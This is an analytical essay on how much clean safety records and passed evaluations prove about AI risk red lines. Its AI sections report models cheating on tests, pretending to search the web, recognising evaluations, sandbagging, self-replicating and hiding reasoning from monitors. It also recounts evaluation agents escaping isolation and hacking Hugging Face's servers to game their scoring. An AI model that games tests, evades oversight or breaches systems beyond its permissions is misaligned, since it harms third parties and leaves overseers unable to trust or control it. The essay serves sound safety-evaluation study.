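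That is the best case, because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. Testing for crashes takes far less driving, because people report them about 170 times as often as deaths. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a fleet crashed no more often than human drivers, and the 100 cars could do that in a month.

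### Challenger and the appeal of past success

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. In one of the solid-fuel boosters, hot gas had burned through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew, but after several of those flights engineers had found O-rings eroded by gas.

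The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the disaster. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management.

Twenty-four flights without a loss could not settle this disagreement. Such a run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and was almost certain if management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. The likelihood ratio is 1.27, which would raise someone's confidence in management's figure from 50% to 56%. By the rule of three, the flights did not exclude a risk as high as 1 in 8. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on management's.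 By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The record was also less clean than the number of safe landings suggests. On one flight, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials argued that this left a safety factor of three, since the ring could have lost three times as much before it failed. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood the erosion, so officials had no basis for assuming that it would stop at a third next time. They had counted each flight with erosion as a success and used it as a reason to accept the same risk on the next launch.

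Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission went well. Others read that a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but that the sun happened to be in a position that let the craft keep sending data. A third group read that, without that luck, the same flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed.

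In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable sandstorm. They knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), report that about three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

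It is a little unfair to fault the people who drove on in the rover experiment. If each storm really had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, it would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time, so they had some reason to suspect that the rover was tougher than the official figure implied. Participants in the spacecraft experiment had no such reason to credit the manager for the outcome, but they still did, even though they knew that the flaw was real and that only luck had kept it from causing harm.

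### Forecasting what has not happened yet

Measuring near misses can also make a clean record more informative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with prompts that have so far drawn only harmless answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The paper calculates each prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. This probability can be a hundred times higher for one prompt than for another, even when both have clean records.

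If people send a million prompts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst prompts, though, and a small test probably won't include the worst prompt that a million users will come up with. To estimate that risk, the researchers convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* (its chance of drawing a harmful answer) into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst of, say, 90,000 prompts.

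Jones and colleagues tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, their forecasts underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

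A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a count of zero harmful answers gives only an upper bound, which doesn't reflect how close the model came to giving one. The method keeps some of the old assumptions. The later prompts have to come from the same source as the test prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. Most of the tests also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because it takes less work to measure.

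OpenAI addresses a different weakness, the arrival of new versions, by replaying past conversations with the new model before release. It used this method for its GPT-5.6 Sol estimates. The conversations come from the old model's users, so they in effect give the new model a realistic test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company can also check its forecasts by repeating the measurements on real conversations after release, which few safety claims allow.

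The forecasts were fairly good for ordinary misbehaviour. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were around ten times the typical one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the worst case for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method. They forecast that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while pretending to search the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute the errors more to mismatches between the simulation and the real product than to changes in what users asked, and think better engineering could remove most of the largest errors.

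Rare categories are harder to predict. In the GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI compared a replay of GPT-5.5 with that model's real traffic and found a median error of only 1.2, with the larger errors concentrated in the rarer categories. Much of that concentration was probably due to chance, since the rate in a category with a handful of cases varies from sample to sample. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method.

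OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, behaviour just under that limit could occur almost 50 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the rarest dangers.

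Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. On average, the simulation did no better than this assumption. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. A previous model's record is a decent guide as long as the new model behaves like the old one, but it becomes unreliable when behaviour changes, which is when people most need a warning.

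### When a clean record is informative

The likelihood ratio and the rule of three both depend on *m*, the number of crossings people would expect to have seen by now if the system were unsafe. It is the number of uses, times the chance of a crossing per use, times the share of crossings that are discovered. If crossings are independent, an unsafe system has a clean record with probability e⁻ᵐ, so the likelihood ratio is eᵐ.

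| Crossings expected by now from an unsafe system (*m*) | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Confidence that the system is below the line, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,100 | 99.9% |

A clean record is strong evidence of safety when an unsafe system would have been seen crossing the line several times by now. Suppose a customer-service model must never reveal another customer's card number. It has handled ten million chats, and its operator would notice half of any leaks. If an unsafe version would leak once in 100,000 chats, the operator should have seen about 50 leaks. Seeing none almost rules out that version, as long as the model and its users haven't changed much. But a version that leaks once in a billion chats would have produced only 0.005 noticed leaks on average, so the clean record is almost no evidence against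 it. Whether that matters depends on how bad one leak would be.

Self-driving cars now have a record that is informative in this way, at least for common accidents. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo (2026), which grew out of Google's project, reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Human drivers injure people often enough that luck is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the figures don't necessarily apply to a mountain road in snow.

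For deaths alone, 220 million miles is still not very many. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over that distance. Even if a fleet had driven that far without killing anyone, the likelihood ratio between a fleet that never kills and one as deadly as human drivers would be about 11. The ratio between a fleet half as deadly as human drivers and one equally deadly would be only 3.3.

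## What a passed evaluation shows

A model that nobody has used yet has no track record, so its developer has to use test results to argue that it is below the red line. The model passes a test if its result stays below the evaluators' warning level, such as one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds.

### How much a pass changes the odds

An evaluation can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that is over the line. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are over the line, and a test has a sensitivity of 60% but also flags 5% of the models below the line. It passes 80 of the 200 models over the line and 760 of the other 800. So 80 of the 840 models that pass, or 9.5%, are over the line.

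Someone who gave a single model a 20% chance of being over the line should therefore still give it a 9.5% chance after it passes. With a sensitivity of 95%, only ten of the 200 models over the line would pass, and the chance would drop to 1.3%.

The likelihood ratio of a pass is

(1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)

With false alarms at 5%, it works out as follows.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being over the line after a pass, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
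|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 17% | 46% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 99% | 95 | 0.3% | 1% |

Developers seldom publish the sensitivity of their tests, partly because it is hard to measure. A hospital can try a new blood test on patients known to have the disease, but evaluators have had few models known to be over a red line. Now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it could give Astra the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and report how many would have flagged it as Critical. Testing one model would give only a rough estimate, but it would still be useful.

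Several passes are much stronger evidence than one if the tests fail for different reasons. OpenAI ran three tests for Critical ability in biology on the GPT-5.6 models, and every score stayed under its indicative threshold. If each test had a sensitivity of 60% and they missed independently, three passes would cut a 20% chance of Critical ability to 1.8%. But all three tests measure how well a model designs or assesses proteins and DNA. A model might pass them all and still be dangerous because it could run a whole engineering project without human help. If the tests always missed the same models, the chance after three passes would be roughly 10%, the same as after one.

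### Why tests miss things

A test can't flag an ability it doesn't cover. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, but it focuses on biology, where it expects the worst harms, and applies those results to the whole category. All seven automated tests it lists for the category concern biology, so they are only indirect evidence about chemical weapons. Dangers that nobody has thought of are a bigger gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and most scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

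Even in an area the tests cover, evaluators have to elicit what the model can do, and some of the largest known errors come from doing this poorly. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review from June 2025, reports that when other researchers repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous still seems to have been right, but its tests could not have shown this. The review also notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a subset of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, and 0.51 on the same subset when METR, an independent evaluator, did. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap.

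An evaluation's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is also a crude way to model many copies working at once, which tests of a single copy leave out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-5.5 ten times on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and the model completed all 32 steps twice. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds. This calculation ignores cooperation between copies, which played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

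Evaluators can rarely test the prohibited act itself, such as helping to build a real weapon, so they use a proxy. OpenAI has four proxies for High ability in biology, all of which test practical laboratory knowledge, because it believes a lack of this knowledge holds novices back. Sol scored above the warning level on virology problems (55.5% against 31%) and on finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (48% against 36.4%). But it scored below the warning level on finding errors in published procedures (43.5% against 54%). A developer that had run only this last test would have recorded a pass, whereas OpenAI ran all four and treated the model as High.

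The fourth proxy was a set of multiple-choice questions that had probably become too easy. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, scored highest of the new models at 84.1%, but still lower than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, meaning that good models all score near the top and the remaining differences are mostly noise. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a lower threshold, but not how close it is to a higher one. The security company Irregular found that Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all 22 challenges in one of its sets, so the results don't show how much harder a challenge either could solve.

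The opposite fault makes passing too easy. While revising its tests of AI research ability, OpenAI found that one included problems no model could have solved under the test conditions. Such problems lower the scores of even the most capable models.

A test result can also be accurate at release and go out of date without any change to the model. Outside developers build scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and a better scaffold can raise performance a great deal. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with only a basic scaffold to the best agents built by outsiders, using a public benchmark of programming tasks. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has narrowed since, though AISI isn't sure whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark is saturated.

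Developers therefore need to pass with a margin. On one of the Critical biology tests, in which the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, Sol scored 0.529 against a warning level of 0.6. A score about 13% higher would have reached that level. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528, so there was no sign of a rapid climb, but better scaffolds have produced gains well above 13% on other tasks.

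### Three answers about one model

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Evaluators estimate it by giving the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a human.

Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The estimate depends heavily on how the cheating is counted.

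| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring honest work, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so the resulting figure may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes can overstate ability, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill that matters for a red line on hacking. If a regulator had set a red line at 100 hours, Sol would have been below it under two of the three ways of counting and above it under the third.

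METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, neither of which suggested that Sol was far ahead of existing models.

This argument is reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it. Most of the confidence came from the prior belief that a model of Sol's generation was unlikely to be over the line. Arguing from the trend would also work least well for a model that jumped far ahead of the trend, which is the kind of model a test most needs to catch.

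OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

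### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, found that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, another recent model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found much higher rates for Astra in its own scenarios, 41.1% at one reasoning-length setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour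 it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

The coding simulations gave stronger evidence of improvement. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, the reduction was about 57%. The suspicion the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out suspicion that they left out of their reasoning.

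A falling rate of test recognition is hard to interpret. Apollo had earlier found that Sol voiced suspicions that it was being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo noted that Sol might have been less aware of the tests, or that its awareness might have become less visible. Models can also guess wrong about what a test is for. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

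Test recognition matters most for red lines on behaviour, since a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. For red lines on capability, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though it could not rule out sandbagging that its monitor missed. Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. But OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

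There is evidence that some models can sandbag, but so far little evidence that they do it unprompted. Still, if a model can hide an ability at will, passing a capability test is informative only if the model is not inclined to hide that ability. Evidence about a model's inclinations comes largely from behavioural tests, which are less reliable when the model recognises that it is being tested.

### One red line, opposite verdicts

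In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed one of the most widely discussed red lines. They told two AI systems to copy themselves and let them run without intervening. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in five of ten.

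OpenAI and Google reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for o1 and Gemini 1.0, which ranked higher on public leaderboards than the models Pan and colleagues tested. Pan and colleagues said they mainly followed the companies' methods but added a scaffold that made the model plan three steps ahead and split its reasoning into more detailed parts. If the scaffold was the only difference, the companies' tests probably had low sensitivity.

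But the Fudan task was easier than escaping from a company's control. The model's files were already in its working folder and the computer had enough power to run a second copy, so the system did not have to steal guarded files or pay for a server. It also did not have to hide from anyone. The researchers could not run the same experiment on o1 or Gemini, which ran on the companies' own servers, so the result doesn't show that the companies had misjudged those models.

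Whether a system passes also depends on how the red line is worded. The Fudan systems crossed the line if it is "no self-replication". The Beijing scientists' line concerns copying without human approval, and a person had ordered the copying in these trials, although the trials showed that the systems needed no further help. If the line means spreading across the internet and staying out of human control, the trials showed nothing close to that.

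A March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, repeated the claim and argued that earlier evaluations had tested only subtasks, whereas this one tested replication from start to finish. AISI's *RepliBench* took the subtask approach further, dividing replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The best model had at least an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine in their hardest versions. The abstract concludes that the five frontier models it covers posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

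A start-to-finish test can leave out the hard parts, as Fudan's did. In a test of separate subtasks, a failure is good evidence of inability only if there is no way around that subtask. In RepliBench, every model failed the identity checks that financial services use, which would make it hard to pay for servers. A year later, Palisade Research, a security research group, had AI agents break into other computers, install the necessary software and launch working copies of themselves there. An agent that can do this doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent servers.

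Scores have risen quickly in both kinds of test. In AISI's trends report, the success rate on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported Palisade's demonstration as the first known of its kind.

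Palisade ran its agents in a test environment, and a commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described the self-replication as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. AISI's report, which covers models up to October 2025, judged success in real conditions unlikely because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without detection. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without instructions. Fudan's 2024 announcement was premature if the red line is about uncontrolled spread, but the companies' low ratings from that time are no longer a guide to what current models can do.

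### What reviewers found in company reports

Outsiders can judge a pass only if the developer explains what would have counted as a failure. AI Lab Watch reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies mostly did not explain this. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat the human expert baseline on three of four tests, and OpenAI thought the fourth was close to saturation. It did not explain why these results put o3 below its High threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

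Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus 4, which might have been over it. This comparison proves little, because the weaker of two models can still be over the threshold. A comparison is better evidence when the more capable model is below the threshold. OpenAI extended its finding that Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity to the smaller Terra and Luna, which scored lower on proxy tests. If Sol is below the threshold and the other two are weaker at hacking, they must be below it too. But if the finding about Sol is wrong, the conclusions about Terra and Luna could also be wrong.

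OpenAI's reports have improved since that review. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a warning level for each biology test and, in most cases, the expert scores or surveys behind it. Linking a score to real danger still requires judgement. For example, OpenAI set the warning level on one Critical test at 30% after consulting its own specialists and surveying 20 independent experts.

Other reviewers looked at what companies disclose or promise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommended more openness where reporting remained limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR's report on Sol did better, since it described METR's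 access and OpenAI's right of review.

Stelling and colleagues scored company policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would reach 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting what their peers already do. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may test its models more carefully than it promises to. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell a pass from a failure.

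### When tests overstate the danger

Developers can reply that their tests err on the side of caution, because they often switch safeguards off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled, as well as a "railfree" version of the model. OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer on the multiple-choice biology test where Terra did best. Ordinary users face refusals and filters, so they may get much less out of the model than the testers did.

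Test environments can also be too easy. AISI judged that Sol could attack small company networks with weak security once it was given access and instructed to attack, but noted that the simulated networks in its tests were much smaller and simpler than real ones. An OECD.AI article, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, lists inflated test scores among the reasons evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

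Testing a model without its safeguards overstates how much harm people could do with the developer's own product, provided that the safeguards stay in place and work. Safeguards differ a lot in strength. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier, but it found weaknesses in every system it tested. If a model's weights are public or stolen, users can remove the safeguards, so a test without them may not overstate the danger at all.

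The reply also doesn't help much with a red line on capability, since a filter doesn't reduce what the underlying model can do. Switching safeguards off makes a capability test more sensitive because refusals no longer lower the score, but it doesn't fix a poor scaffold, too few attempts or a badly chosen proxy.

A cautious test that wrongly flags many models below the line makes a pass more reassuring only if it also catches more of the models over it. If a test flags 95% of the models over the line and 30% of those below it, a pass cuts a 20% chance of being over the line to 1.8%, almost as low as with few false alarms. But if it catches only 60% of the models over the line, the same rate of false alarms leaves the chance at 12.5%, which is worse than the 9.5% in the original example.

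## The Hugging Face break-in and a rating below "Critical"

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.6 models were below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. Most of the attacking agents ran on a different model, which OpenAI never released, so the break-in does not by itself show that the rating was wrong.

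### What OpenAI claimed on 9 July

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) High in cybersecurity. In tests, Sol and Terra found software flaws and built parts of attacks, but they could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

For its main test of Critical ability, OpenAI set Sol to work on widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol had a lot of computing power and could follow many leads in parallel for days. It found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, because Sol struggled to decide which leads deserved more effort and to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

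Two outside groups, Irregular and AISI, also tested Sol. Irregular gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. It completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. It never finished a second simulation with extra defences, although it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

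OpenAI therefore had better evidence for this rating than developers had for many of the passes that AI Lab Watch criticised. But Sol may have been only slightly below "Critical", since it came within two steps of completing an attack on a network with some protection.

### The break-in

While OpenAI was preparing to publish the card, it was running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym on several models, using tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was a running copy of a model, equipped with tools. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. By 8 July, the day before the card appeared, some agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages.

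According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents then ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.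 They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They could already produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, 12 days after the GPT-5.6 rating was published, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack.

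OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in an evaluation and decided it did not need to stop. These incidents showed that agents were already getting around OpenAI's controls, although they did not prove Critical ability. Anyone who relied only on the published test scores would have missed these warnings.

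### The dispute over whether a model had reached Critical

In its August report, OpenAI concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Seven weeks earlier, it had reported that Sol and Terra could not do something similar. Before the August report, outsiders had also asked whether one of OpenAI's models was Critical.

Several of them spoke to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported a Critical rating. OpenAI did not answer the question, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said a review was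 under way.

The answer mattered because a Critical rating would have triggered the framework's halt rule, even for a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Meeting either of the threshold's two conditions would have been enough for that rating.

The first condition, on zero-day exploits, covers "all severity levels" and "many" critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that the wording on severity left room for dispute, because the exploits used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The number of targets is also an obstacle, because the agents used several unknown flaws but mostly against the systems of two companies, which is hardly "many".

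The second condition, a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, is harder to rule out. OpenAI described the environments as hardened and acknowledged that no human had directed the agents. Its framework lists operations that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations. It also lists hacking of "OpenAI infrastructure" among the dangers that justify the Critical threshold, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to part of that infrastructure.

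OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's defences were not strong enough to count as hardened, or that a group carried out the attack while the threshold concerns a single model. The framework does not specify how strong a target's defences must be, so people who agree on all the facts of the break-in can disagree about the rating.

OpenAI promised in late July to review the incident under the framework. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and called it the first model at that level, so the research model behind the break-in had not received the rating. By then OpenAI had stopped using the research model and locked away its weights. This removed the immediate danger but did not settle whether the research model had met the threshold.

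A rating of High might also have been enough to require better safeguards, whether or not the model reached Critical. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of omitting protections against a model's own misconduct when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly could act this way, and asked where the safeguards were.

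### From High to Critical in 54 days

Astra, the next model OpenAI planned to release, took no part in the Hugging Face attack. Another internal model from the same family, with different later training, was involved in the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, citing the break-in and Astra. It had also paused a form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

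The Critical rating followed on 1 September, and the release on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a handful of partners, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access would initially be limited to businesses. OpenAI's safety overview listed stronger safeguards but also a new weakness. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

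A rating can quickly stop describing a company's best system. OpenAI went from a new flagship below Critical to one above it in 54 days. Astra's rating doesn't show that Sol's was wrong, because Astra was a more capable model. But anyone who took Sol's July rating as a sign that OpenAI was still a long way from Critical ability would have been mistaken.

### Why the break-in does not refute the GPT-5.6 rating

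Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents took part, so perhaps 35 ran on Sol. The two models were comparable in scale, so a regulator who sorted models by size would have put them together, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents.

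The Sol agents mostly used what others had found. One repeated another agent's attack and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but failed to get wider access. Another Sol agent took a credential from the agents' shared message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. None of this shows that Sol could have planned and completed the break-in alone, so it does not contradict OpenAI's claim about Sol.

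The incident doesn't confirm the claim either, because Wijk and colleagues don't say how many Sol agents OpenAI started. If there were only a few, the 5% of attackers that were Sol agents could be a large share of them. If there were thousands, Sol may have been less able to find the message board or less inclined to join in.

The Sol agents' conduct also suggests a limit to the July test. Sol's main weakness in that test was choosing the right lead and developing it into a working attack. In the break-in, other agents had already done that work, and Sol could use the result. A model can therefore fail a test that requires a complete attack and still contribute to one when a stronger partner handles the steps it is weak at.

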